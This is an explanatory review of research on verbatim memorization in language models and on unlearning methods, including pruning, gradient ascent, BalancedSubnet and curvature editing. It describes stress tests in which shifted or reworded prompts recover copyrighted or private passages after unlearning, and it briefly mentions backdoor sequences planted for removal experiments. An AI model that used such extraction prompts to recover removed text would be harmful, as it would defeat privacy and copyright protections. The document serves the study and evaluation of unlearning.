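# Why distributed verbatim memorization makes memorized text hard to unlearn

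## What memorized text is and what removing it would require

Verbatim memorization is a language model's ability to output a long stretch of its training text exactly when given a suitable prompt. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until these predictions fit a huge collection of text. Most of what the model learns this way is general, such as grammar, common knowledge or the usual structure of a contract, but it can also reproduce some passages word for word.

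People want to remove memorized passages mostly because of copyright and privacy. According to the Stanford AI Lab, The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and attached a 127-page exhibit showing GPT-4's reproductions of its articles. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have companies erase their personal data, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody has settled how that right applies to a model trained on the data.

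### The test for memorization

The usual test for memorization gives the model the first k tokens, called the prefix, of an n-token passage from the training data. The model then generates the remaining n−k tokens by greedy decoding, picking the most probable token at every step. The passage counts as memorized if the output matches the true continuation exactly. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a training set that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model is prompted with "My phone number is" and its most likely continuation is "555-6789", the text counts as memorized.

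Real tests use longer passages. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 125 million weights, 50 tokens of a paragraph and compared its output with the next 50. They scored each attempt by exact match length, the number of output tokens that match the true continuation before the first mismatch. Of 13,450 paragraphs from the model's training set, 442 reached the full 50 and 12,422 scored 10 or less. Fewer than 600 fell in between, so at this length the model usually recites either all of the continuation or little of it.

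The test can err in both directions. A model may complete a passage simply because the passage is easy to guess. To measure how often this happens, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and stock phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size that had been trained on the passages completed 40%. The problem is worse when the continuation is short. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) prompted OLMo 2 32B with Wikipedia text and asked for only 10 tokens. The model reproduced passages from outside its training data about 24% as often as passages from inside it.

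The opposite error, missing text that the model has memorized, matters more for unlearning. Carlini and colleagues found that the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced 33% of the test passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450, so the shorter prompts missed much of what it had memorized. Failure to reproduce a passage is therefore weak evidence that it is gone, yet researchers report this as success in most unlearning experiments.

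### The parts of the model

Nearly all the models in this research are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every token. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. GPT-Neo 125M has 12 layers, so a 50-token prefix produces 600 hidden states.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"; some papers write "feed-forward network"). Attention heads carry information between positions: at each token, a head draws on the hidden states of that token and earlier ones, and gives some of them more weight than others. GPT-Neo 125M has 12 heads per layer. The MLP layer works on one position at a time. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, write its computation as

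$$h = \sigma(Wx), \qquad o = Vh = \sum_i h_i v_i$$

Here x is the incoming hidden state, W and V are weight matrices, σ is a simple nonlinear function and o is the output. Each entry h_i of the middle vector is a neuron that sets how much of the column v_i is added to the output. Switching off one neuron removes one term from the sum and leaves the others unchanged, which makes neurons convenient to remove.

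A model's weights are the same at every token position and for every prompt, but its hidden states exist only while it processes a particular text. Unlearning methods that edit the model change its weights, whereas many experiments on how models recite memorized text change hidden states. A result about one does not apply to the other without further argument.

### What counts as success

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that chosen training text no longer influences it, without retraining from scratch. The text to be removed is the forget set, and the text on which behaviour should stay the same is the retain set. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defends a strict definition in which the retain set is all the other training data, and the ideal is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. Because training is partly random, it could produce a range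 of models. Exact unlearning matches the distribution of those models, and approximate unlearning comes within a stated distance of it.

One could retrain the model without the disputed text, but for a large model this costs far too much to repeat whenever someone objects to a passage. Developers also can't delete the text as they would a row from a database, because nobody can identify which of the model's parameters hold a given training example.

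A model retrained without the passage may still recite it if quotations survive elsewhere in the data, and Bogen and colleagues stress that removing data gives no guarantee about outputs in general. They distinguish removal, which concerns the data's influence on the weights, from suppression, which concerns only the outputs. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for removal. The gap between removing data and controlling outputs is very wide for a request like "forget Spiderman", because no list of training examples captures the target. It is narrower for a long exact passage. A model that never saw 50 tokens of unusual prose has almost no chance of producing them, so a model that still produces them under some prompt has clearly not reached the ideal.

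That gives two practical demands. The passage must not come back under any prompt, and the model's other abilities must survive.

"Any prompt" should exclude prompts that contain the passage. A capable model will repeat whatever text the user tells it to repeat, and Cooper and colleagues found that it does so equally well for text it has never seen, so repeating a supplied passage isn't evidence of memorization. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measure forgetting with two scores. For the first, they prompt the model with prefixes of every length and record how much of the true continuation appears. For the second, they count the tokens the model predicts correctly when it sees the true text up to that point. They consider a passage forgotten once both scores are no higher than the average for text outside the training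 data. This threshold is sensible because it allows for ordinary guessing. But both scores rely on true prefixes that start at the beginning of the passage, and a user may start in the middle or get a word wrong.

Researchers commonly check whether a model's other abilities survive by measuring perplexity, or how badly the model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives each true next token. A perplexity of 20 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens. A rise after an edit is a sign of damage. Jang and colleagues doubted that perplexity is the best gauge of damage from unlearning and relied mainly on nine classification benchmarks and four dialogue tasks.

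Unlearning must stop a model from reproducing the passage while preserving its other abilities. Meeting only one of these demands is trivial, since a model that answers "I don't know" to everything meets the first and an unchanged model meets the second.

### Gradient ascent and pruning

Gradient descent trains a model by computing, for every weight, which direction of change would make the training text more probable, then taking a small step in that direction. The basic unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses the direction, so each step makes the passages to be forgotten (the forget set) less probable. Jang and colleagues introduced this method for specific token sequences in language models.

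Gradient ascent on its own tends to wreck the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the loss it increases has no upper bound, and that the updates do not shrink once the passage has become improbable. The weights keep changing until general performance drops towards zero and the model writes gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. They propose a different loss, whose updates shrink as the passage becomes unlikely.

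The more common remedy adds a penalty for change on the retain set. In the version that *TOFU* (2024), an unlearning benchmark built on invented author biographies, lists as "KL minimization", the method minimizes

$$-L(\text{forget set}) + \mathrm{KL}(\text{original model} \,\|\, \text{edited model})_{\text{retain set}}$$

L is the ordinary prediction loss, and the minus sign means that training raises it on the forget set. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the edited model's predictions have moved from the original's. A simpler variant keeps the ordinary loss low on the retain set instead. Either way, the penalty covers only the text in the retain set, which is usually a small sample, so damage to predictions on other text can go unnoticed.

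Pruning sets chosen weights or neurons to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, instead of adjusting weights gradually. Its success depends on which ones are chosen, so it requires localization, the identification of the weights, neurons or attention heads responsible for a behaviour. One way to localize is to switch off neurons one at a time and measure how much worse the model predicts the passage. Another is to train a mask, a set of on/off switches over frozen weights, to pick out the few parts needed to recite the passage. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compares 17 mitigations, including both neuron and weight pruning.

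Chang and colleagues consider pruning a better test of localization than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can adjust weights in so many ways that it can suppress a passage by changing weights that had little to do with storing it. Pruning can only set weights to zero, so if it removes the passage cleanly, that is decent evidence that the weights storing it were correctly identified.

### Three senses of "distributed"

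Researchers often say that memorized text is hard to unlearn because it is distributed through the model. The word "distributed" covers three separate claims, each of which would make unlearning hard in a different way.

Distributed memorization can mean that the information is spread over many token positions. The model then draws on several words of the prefix and on the words it has already produced, so no single hidden state in the prompt determines the whole continuation. Blocking one prompt is not enough, because a different stretch of the same passage, or a reworded prefix, may lead to hidden states that also produce the memorized text.

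Memorized text can also be stored across many weights in different layers, each contributing a little. Removing any one small part of the model would then not remove the text. Pruning half a percent of the neurons, for example, would at best weaken the model's ability to recite it.

It can also mean entanglement, where the model uses the same weights to recite memorized text and for general language ability. Removing those weights would damage that general ability, even if we knew exactly which weights were responsible for the recitation.

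Any one of these claims can be true without the others. Because the same weights operate at every position, a single attention head could in principle feed information into all 50 tokens of a continuation, so a passage spread over many positions could be stored in one place. A passage could also occupy a hundred thousand weights that have no other function. They would be hard to find, but deleting them would not affect anything else the model does. A few neurons can also be easy to find and still have several functions. Chang and colleagues located neurons whose removal disrupted a target passage but also disrupted other memorized passages. Even this overlap is not quite entanglement with general ability, since weights might serve many memorized texts and little else.

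Each of these claims therefore needs its own evidence. Swapping hidden states and observing the output gives evidence about token positions. Testing whether storage is concentrated requires changing a limited set of weights and checking whether the model still reproduces the passage. Detecting entanglement also requires measuring what else got worse, though a clumsy edit can cause damage that a better one would have avoided.

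### Dedicated storage or reconstruction

The disagreement about unlearning reflects two hypotheses about how a model reproduces memorized text, which *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) contrasts. Under the dedicated-storage hypothesis, certain weights or mechanisms specialize in recalling memorized text. Removing the text would then mainly require finding those weights and disabling them, and the rest of the model would work as before.

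On the reconstruction hypothesis, the model rebuilds the passage token by token with features that it learned from language in general. For example, a model that has memorized a software licence doesn't need a stored copy to predict "conditions" after "terms and", because any competent model would predict that word. It needs information specific to the passage only where its general ability would predict the wrong token. Little of what the model uses to reproduce the passage is therefore specific to it, and an edit that targets all of it would also damage the model's ability to predict ordinary phrases.

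Huang and colleagues argue for reconstruction, based on causal experiments on hidden states. Some of the best evidence for the opposing view comes from Stoehr and colleagues, who found one attention head especially involved in recital, though they also report that memorization extends across several layers.

The two hypotheses differ only on entanglement, since dedicated weights could also be numerous and act at many token positions. Each hypothesis may be right about different tokens. In the same passage, a model may produce common words through general ability and a rare name or number through something more like storage. An edit could then stop the model from reciting the passage by disrupting one such token, but a prompt that begins just after that token could restart the recitation.

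## How a model produces a memorized passage

Comparing a model that has memorized a passage with a nearly identical model that never trained on it helps distinguish reconstruction from dedicated storage. Huang and colleagues built such pairs from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the training data and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

### Two models that differ by a few passages

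Both models in a pair start from the same checkpoint and continue training on the same text in the same order, except that at regular intervals the researchers replace one of the treatment model's training examples with a passage they want it to memorize. The control model never trains on those passages, so any difference between the two models should come from the passages.

The team collected 100 passages of 256 tokens, all published after Pythia's training data cutoff, and checked that none overlapped with that data by more than 50 characters. They also made a copy of each passage with its tokens in random order. To measure memorization, they prompted the model with stretches of 8 to 64 tokens and recorded the longest continuation it reproduced exactly.

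The experiments started from checkpoints at 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 training steps, in models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Later checkpoints memorized longer stretches from the same number of repetitions. The larger model also memorized more after 20 repetitions than the smaller one did after 40. This is consistent with the idea that models reconstruct memorized passages, since a better model already predicts more of a passage and has less left to learn.

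The models generally memorized shuffled text less well than the originals, except for the 2.8-billion-parameter model when it started from the 10,000-step checkpoint. If a model just stored each passage by linking it to an unusual combination of words, shuffled text should be at least as easy to memorize, because it is full of such combinations. But later checkpoints were better than earlier ones at memorizing shuffled text too, so general training seems to improve a model's ability to store nearly arbitrary strings as well as its ability to predict ordinary prose.

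### Swapping the hidden states of the prefix

Huang and colleagues next tested which tokens of a memorized continuation depend on the prefix. They replaced the hidden state at one prefix position and layer with the hidden state at the same position and layer from a random text, then checked whether the model still predicted the memorized token. They repeated this for every prefix position and layer.

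A token depends strongly on the prefix if there is at least one place where a swap nearly always changes the prediction. It doesn't depend on the prefix if no swap makes a difference. (The formula printed in the paper takes a maximum where this definition needs a minimum, which looks like a slip.)

The first token of the continuation always depends on the prefix, because the model computes it directly from the prefix's last hidden state. Fewer of the later tokens depended on the prefix. Many depended instead on the grammar of nearby text. For example, a closing parenthesis depended on the opening one, and a direct object depended on its verb. Where the text had no clear structure, tokens depended more on relatively rare words in the prefix. Huang and colleagues ran this test on the 160-million-parameter model and found similar patterns in a 6.9-billion-parameter model.

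Most of the dependence passed through the middle layers. There, a hidden state reflects the surrounding text as well as the word at its own position, so a differently worded prefix can produce a similar state. For example, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce the rest of the opening sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* when the prompt changed the Dursleys' address to number ten or to Oak Street. It failed when "glad" replaced "proud", but succeeded with a looser paraphrase that used "delighted".

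The researchers conclude that no single hidden state in the prefix encodes the whole passage. That seems right, but the test may overestimate how many tokens are independent of the prefix, because it replaces only one hidden state at a time. If two states carry the same information, replacing either one alone leaves the prediction unchanged.

### Moving hidden states between the models

Comparison with the control model shows more directly how much of a recitation is ordinary prediction. Huang and colleagues took about 2,000 tokens from 120 sequences that a 160-million-parameter treatment model had memorized. The control model, which had never trained on these sequences, predicted about 25% of the tokens correctly. The sample included shuffled text, so the share for normal prose is probably higher.

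For the remaining tokens, the researchers gave both models the same prefix and copied hidden states from the treatment model into the control model. If the control model then produced the memorized token, the copied states had supplied the missing information. This method only makes sense if the two models represent information in the same way. To check this, the researchers copied the states after the last layer, and the control model produced the right next token 85% of the time. This result is weak evidence about lower layers, though, because after the last layer the model only has to convert the state into token probabilities.

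The most informative version of the experiment tests one component at a time, such as the MLP layer at a given depth. It compares how often the control model produces the memorized token under three conditions:

- p_none: the control model receives treatment states from around the MLP layer, but the MLP layer still works on the control model's own input.
- p_in: the MLP layer also receives the treatment model's input, which it processes with the control model's weights.
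- p_out: the control model receives the finished output of the treatment model's MLP layer.

The researchers combine these into a ratio:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}} - p_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three rates are 10%, 40% and 60%. Then R = (40 − 10)/(60 − 10) = 0.6, so the control model's MLP layer, given the right input, provides 60% of the improvement from importing the treatment model's output. A high R therefore means that weights never trained on the passage can produce much of the improvement in reciting it.

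R was above 50% for most MLP and attention layers. It fell to about 30% for MLP layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4, where Huang and colleagues think the model probably stores memorized information. Stoehr and colleagues also found signs of memorization in low layers. Even in those four layers, the control model's weights provided nearly a third of the effect, so Huang and colleagues argue that the memorized information would be hard to isolate.

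The same numbers are also consistent with dedicated storage. If a model stored passages in a few low layers and used its other layers normally, R would be high in most places and low in a few, which roughly matches the results. The experiment is good evidence that recitation relies on general machinery, but weaker evidence that the part specific to a passage can't be removed.

Huang and colleagues found further evidence for this by freezing the attention weights and training only the MLP layers. When a passage appeared once every 10,000 examples, the model still memorized 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as when all its weights could change. The attention learned from ordinary text was mostly sufficient for memorization, and the MLP layers could store the new information. When the passage appeared a fifth as often, training the MLP layers alone no longer produced memorization.

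Copying states at a single layer could make the control model produce one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four in a row. The researchers take this as further evidence that the information is distributed across tokens. But after the first token, the control model has to process its own output with weights that never learned the passage, which could also explain the result. The control model would fail in the same way even if the treatment model stored the passage in a small set of weights and used them at every position.

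### Completing text that was not in the training data

If recitation is partly ordinary prediction, a model should sometimes complete a passage that was not in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and collected 151,598 training sequences of 50 tokens whose second half the model produced exactly when given the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed 40% of them, and the rate was 40% to 48% across the four model sizes they tried.

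Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment on another open model, OLMo-2-1B, with 1,000 deleted sequences. Their new model completed 74.4% of them. Many of the memorized documents they found were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions.

Near-copies also explain much of Liu and colleagues' result. For example, the model could still complete the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution because other pages quoted it with small changes. When the team also deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, the completion rate fell to about 1%, though this filter removed 31% of the training data. The sequences the model still completed were mostly predictable patterns such as the alphabet or a multiplication table. The 40% figure therefore overstates the case for reconstruction, because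 a model that learned a passage from near-copies has still memorized it.

Huang and colleagues examined passages that a model seemed to have memorized after seeing them only a few times. Just over half were templates whose variable parts appeared in the prompt, and most of the others were simple sequences or variants of more common text. A checkpoint saved before the model had seen the passage could often already produce it. When they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on a new passage just once, using their largest training batches, it reproduced at most about 12 tokens of the passage.

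Even a model retrained without the forget set, the usual ideal for unlearning, can reproduce some of the deleted text. An unlearned model that completes a licence or a famous quotation therefore hasn't necessarily failed, and its completion rate should be compared with that of a model that never trained on the text. This caveat hardly matters for distinctive prose with no near-copies.

### Whether memorization and general ability separate during training

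Memorization and basic language ability developed together in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, with no early stage in which the model learned grammar first and memorized later. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. In the 1-billion-parameter model, passages that the finished model could recite became easier to predict than comparison passages within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorized passages. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at around the same time.

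Memorization and general language ability can develop together without sharing all the same weights. Eichin and colleagues estimated how much each weight had contributed to learning 64 memorized passages, then set the most influential ones to zero. In the 1-billion-parameter model, removing about one in 50,000 of the weights outside the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) stopped the recitation. The loss on comparison text rose by less than 0.1, an increase in perplexity of at most about 10%. They report that a similar range of edits worked in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

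This is the strongest evidence here against thorough entanglement, but it has limits. The researchers chose the weights using the same 64 passages on which they tested the edit, and they prompted each passage with its original 32-token prefix. They say the effects on robustness and on other predictions are unclear. The edit may also have disabled a general mechanism for recitation while leaving the information about each passage in place. In the same model, zeroing one attention head in the first layer left only 6 of the 64 passages recitable, but raised the loss on other text by about 0.25, or roughly 28% in perplexity. A similar search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more.

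### From token positions to weights

Huang and colleagues' swaps concern token positions, so they don't show how many weights hold the passage. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the general point that a component can be important in experiments on hidden states even if its own parameters don't implement the ability being studied, because it may just pass on information that other weights produced.

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, found that a small part of the model can control recitation. They searched GPT-Neo 125M for the circuit, or set of connections between components, that matters when the model starts to recite a passage. Disrupting 0.43% of the connections cut its accuracy on memorized tokens from 97% to 12%, even after recitation had begun. Connections that mattered only for continuing a passage could not reliably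 start one. They suggest that a compact trigger starts the recitation, while the stored information is more widely spread. However, the circuit worked poorly when they set its signals to zero instead of replacing them with signals from matched text, so it doesn't translate directly into a pruning method.

Some evidence also casts doubt on how general the shared machinery is. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, trained classifiers on the attention patterns of Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. For memorized passages that were not easy to guess from the prefix, the most distinctive patterns were links between neighbouring tokens in the last layers. They think this supports Huang and colleagues' account, in which the model fills gaps between memorized tokens. But the models relied more on the intermediate layers for text they had not memorized, so Dentan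 and colleagues conclude that recitation uses different language abilities from ordinary prediction. Their evidence is indirect, since they studied only attention and did not remove any part of the models.

The cross-model results are even narrower. They come from models with 160 million parameters, and R measures success on one token at a time, so a high R doesn't mean that the control model's weights could produce a whole passage. *Hubble* (2025) provides larger models that could be tested, in pairs with 1 or 8 billion parameters where one model's training data contains inserted text. But each of these models was trained on at least 100 billion tokens, so the two models in a pair may differ too much for hidden states to transfer as easily as they did between Huang and colleagues' models, which had trained separately only briefly.

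## How unlearning and editing methods perform under test

If differently worded prompts can lead a model to the same hidden states, a passage that seems unlearned may come back when someone changes the prompt. Huang and colleagues designed stress tests to check for this. They took passages that GPT-Neo 125M could recite, each with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation, and applied an unlearning method to make the model forget them. They then tried about 1,000 altered versions of the original prompt for each passage.

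### Altered prompts

Some of the altered prompts extended up to 20 tokens into the continuation, and some started later in the prefix but kept at least its last 20 tokens. Others replaced a single word with a similar one, using about ten substitutes that ChatGPT had suggested for each word.

The team tested three methods. Gradient ascent ran for 10 steps. Sparse fine-tuning, a method from Stoehr and colleagues, changed only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Neuron pruning removed 0.1% of the neurons. The table gives the average exact match length out of 50 tokens, counting, for each passage, only the most successful altered prompt of each type.

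| Method | Original prompt | Position-shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages that the model could reproduce in full rose from 22% with the original prompt to 56% with the altered prompts.

One of the published examples is a notice about citing California court opinions. After gradient ascent, the model started the continuation correctly, then wrote "rule 8. coli" where the notice has "rule 8.1115(b)", and did not return to the correct text. When the prompt included the notice up to "rule 8.11", the model finished it word for word. The edit seems to have broken the recitation at one point and left the rest intact. Replacing the opening words "NOT TO BE" with "stay" also brought back the whole notice.

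Taking the best of many prompts is reasonable if the concern is a determined user, but it biases the results toward recovery. The position-shifted set includes the original prompt, so its score can't fall below the original one, and its longest prompts include 20 tokens of the answer. Huang and colleagues don't report results for a control model that never trained on the passages, so it is unclear how much of the gain is ordinary prediction, especially for boilerplate like the court notice.

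Guessing probably doesn't explain most of the gain, though. The reworded prompts reveal none of the continuation and worked nearly as well. In another recovered passage, the model reproduced a long hexadecimal code in full once the prompt started a few characters later. No model could work out that code from general ability. The model could have learned it from other documents, since it is a standard constant in Ethereum blockchain records, but either way the edit had not removed it.

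Neuron pruning performed best, but the pruned model often produced repetitive text when the prompt changed, so its low scores partly reflect damage to the model. Given the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet, it repeated a saying about the world being a book, but it completed the rest of the excerpt correctly when given a few more lines. Huang and colleagues don't report perplexity for these edits, so their claim that unlearning harms the model rests here on the repetitive text and on measurements in earlier papers.

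### Seventeen methods on planted text

Sakarvadia and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion after comparing three regularizers, three kinds of fine-tuning and eleven unlearning methods, five of which they designed. They worked mostly with tiny models of 0.4 to 10 million parameters, trained on number sequences or Wikipedia text. Because harmful recitation is hard to separate from useful recitation in real text, they planted the material they wanted to remove.

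The researchers planted two kinds of altered sequences in the training data, noise and backdoors. For noise, they shifted random tokens up or down by one, so that 2, 4, 6, 8 might become 2, 4, 6, 9. They then prompted the model with the clean opening and counted the sequence as memorized if the model continued with the exact altered version. For a backdoor, they put a single repeated token after a trigger. A backdoor is closer to a simple rule than to a memorized passage, and the models learned it within a few passes through the data.

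Regularizers change the training process to discourage memorization in the first place:

- Spectral norm regularization penalizes weight matrices that respond strongly to small changes in their input.
- Loss truncation skips the training examples that the model predicts worst.
- Example-tied dropout reserves some weights for individual examples and deletes those weights after training.

None of the regularizers worked reliably. In a four-layer number model, spectral norm regularization cut recitation of noise from 35% to 0.05% with almost no loss of accuracy, but the model still reproduced nearly all the backdoors. Loss truncation did no better on backdoors, probably because the model learned them so fast that they were soon no longer among its worst predictions. Example-tied dropout removed almost all the memorization but reduced accuracy from 97% to 42%. Regularizers also slowed training,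 with spectral norm regularization adding about four hours to one run, and they can't help with a model that is already trained.

Fine-tuning for five more passes through the ordinary data, together with corrected versions of the planted sequences, removed all the noise and all the backdoors. Accuracy in the number model didn't drop, and perplexity in the language model improved from 57 to 52 in the noise test. Sakarvadia and colleagues reject this method as too slow, since it took about an hour on a model with 7 million parameters, while their preferred unlearning method took a minute and a half. Training on the corrected sequences alone took five seconds but raised perplexity to 75.

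Further training on other text is expensive for large models, which is a fair objection to it. But it did the least damage of the removal methods tested in the language model, which suggests that removal need not harm general ability. Planted noise may be easier to remove without harm, however, because it has less in common with the text that the model must predict well.

### BalancedSubnet

The preferred method, BalancedSubnet, trains a mask with an on/off switch for every weight to identify the few weights important for reciting the memorized text, then sets those weights to zero. Gradient descent can't train on/off switches directly, so the method computes gradients as if the switches varied continuously.

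Subnet, an earlier version of BalancedSubnet, selected weights using only the memorized text and often picked ones that were also important for other tasks. BalancedSubnet adds a retain term, which penalizes choosing weights that matter for predicting other text. Both versions removed nearly all the backdoors from the number model, but accuracy was 62% after Subnet and 97% after BalancedSubnet.

Sakarvadia and colleagues then applied eight of the unlearning methods to Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using 505 memorized passages for each. The table compares BalancedSubnet with four other methods.

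| Method | Recited, 2.8B | Perplexity, 2.8B | Recited, 6.9B | Perplexity, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 53.47% | 21.98 | 89.31% | 19.46 |
| BalancedSubnet | 9.11% | 23.02 | 6.53% | 22.73 |
| Subnet | 9.90% | 30.08 | 3.17% | 29.41 |
| Greedy (weights) | 4.36% | 32.35 | 1.39% | 34.57 |
| Activations (neurons) | 8.91% | 27.90 | 7.13% | 25.53 |
| Slimming (neurons) | 31.88% | 23.22 | 58.02% | 20.14 |

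Greedy, which searches for the responsible weights step by step, removed the most memorized text. But it raised the larger model's perplexity by 78% and took ten hours, compared with less than four minutes for BalancedSubnet. Slimming did little damage, but the larger model still recited most of the text it had memorized.

The researchers conclude that unlearning methods, and BalancedSubnet in particular, remove memorized information "rapidly and precisely". The results clearly show that these methods are fast. They also show that much of the damage from other methods came from a poor choice of weights, since adding a retain term avoided most of it.

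The word "precisely" is harder to defend. Perplexity rose by 5% in the smaller model and 17% in the larger one, and the edited models still reproduced 46 and 33 of the 505 passages, respectively. The larger model had more to unlearn, so its larger rise in perplexity doesn't show that entanglement grows with size. The test was also lenient. It used prompts of a fixed length and required an exact match, so a single wrong token counted as successful removal, and nobody tried altered prompts on these edited models.

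### Removing directions of low curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) retested BalancedSubnet on a different model, OLMo-2 7B, and compared it with their own editing method, which needs no list of passages to forget.

The edit relies on the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorized passage, some directions have very high curvature because a small change to the weights along them ruins the recitation. These directions differ from passage to passage, so each is almost flat when curvature is averaged over a lot of text, while directions that many texts depend on stay curved. Removing the flattest directions should therefore disrupt recitation and leave widely shared abilities intact.

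To estimate the average curvature for a weight matrix W, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model and computed two matrices:

$$A = \mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]$$

Here a is the vector entering W, and g is the gradient of the loss at its output. Let v_j be the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues μ_j, and u_i the eigenvectors of G, with eigenvalues λ_i. Each pair of eigenvectors defines one direction in which W can change, and the curvature in that direction is approximately λ_iμ_j. The matrix can then be written as a sum over these directions:

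$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j$$

The edit keeps the pairs with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and sets C_ij to zero for the rest. Merullo and colleagues applied it to two MLP matrices in each of three late layers. The edit is a kind of pruning, but each component it removes is a pattern across the whole matrix, so it can target information stored across many weights.

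The first test of both methods used memorized passages from the training data, with 64-token prefixes and 48-token continuations. Half of the passages were used to train BalancedSubnet and tune the curvature edit, and the other half to test them. In a second test, the model had to produce the last 8 tokens of each of 512 historical quotations. Before any edit, the model completed 99.9% of both sets.

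After BalancedSubnet, the model still reproduced 6.0% of the test passages and 60.0% of the quotations. After the curvature edit, it reproduced 3.4% of the passages and 16.1% of the quotations. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 23.6 with BalancedSubnet and to 22.8 with the curvature edit.

Whether the 60.0% is a failure depends on the goal. A developer who wants to stop all recitation would prefer the curvature edit. But BalancedSubnet's training did not target the quotations, and a method that removes only the requested text should leave them intact.

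The 6.0% result is a bigger problem for the claim of precise removal. BalancedSubnet was not trained on the test passages, yet the edit stopped the model from reciting nearly all of them. The edit seems to have disabled something that many memorized passages share, rather than the stored content of the passages used in training it.

### What the curvature edit costs

The edited model got much worse at some tasks than at others, which the rise in perplexity barely shows. Its scores were 95% to 106% of the original on tests of logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions that came with a source text. They were only 74% to 86% of the original on questions that required it to recall facts unaided, and 66% to 74% on mathematics.

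The damage from editing can be as narrow as one wrong addition. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models both calculated that Charleston has 80 and Toulouse 160, then wrote the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model correctly answered 260, but the edited one answered 220.

The model recalled common kinds of facts, such as a country's largest city, about as well as before, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. Merullo and colleagues aren't sure why arithmetic is so fragile. The model may have memorized individual sums, or exact calculation may depend on specialized directions that few other tasks use. Either way, the results are evidence that memorization is entangled with particular abilities rather than with language ability as a whole.

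Merullo and colleagues also repeated the position-shift test. With shifted prompts, the average exact match length rose from 4.6 to 9.8 tokens after BalancedSubnet and from 6.6 to 13.3 after the curvature edit. Both methods resisted shifted prompts much better than gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning did in Huang and colleagues' tests, where the averages reached 35 and 36. They did not clearly outperform the older neuron pruning, whose average rose from 4 to 14, and these comparisons are rough because the models and passages differed. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have fully removed any memorized text, and they expect some of it to return with further training.

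### Two results from 2026

A method can also remove more than it should. *SAUL* (Choi, Yang and Park, 2026) presents an unlearning method built on the principle "forget enough, but no more than necessary". It trains the model to predict the retain set well while keeping its loss on the forget set above a chosen threshold. Once the loss is safely above the threshold, the method stops pushing the model to forget.

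On MUSE Books, a benchmark for removing the Harry Potter books from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the method reduced the verbatim memorization score from 99.8 to 0.00. That is below the usual target, which is the 14.3 scored by a model retrained without the books. The score for knowledge that the model should have kept fell from 66.9 to 48.25, while the retrained model scored 74.5.

Some of this loss may have been avoidable. Choi and colleagues chose settings meant to lower the model's score for knowledge of the books' content to about 5, far below the retrained model's 28.9. Gentler settings might have preserved more. The table gives a margin of error, but the appendix describes the MUSE Books results as coming from a single run, so they may be less certain than they look.

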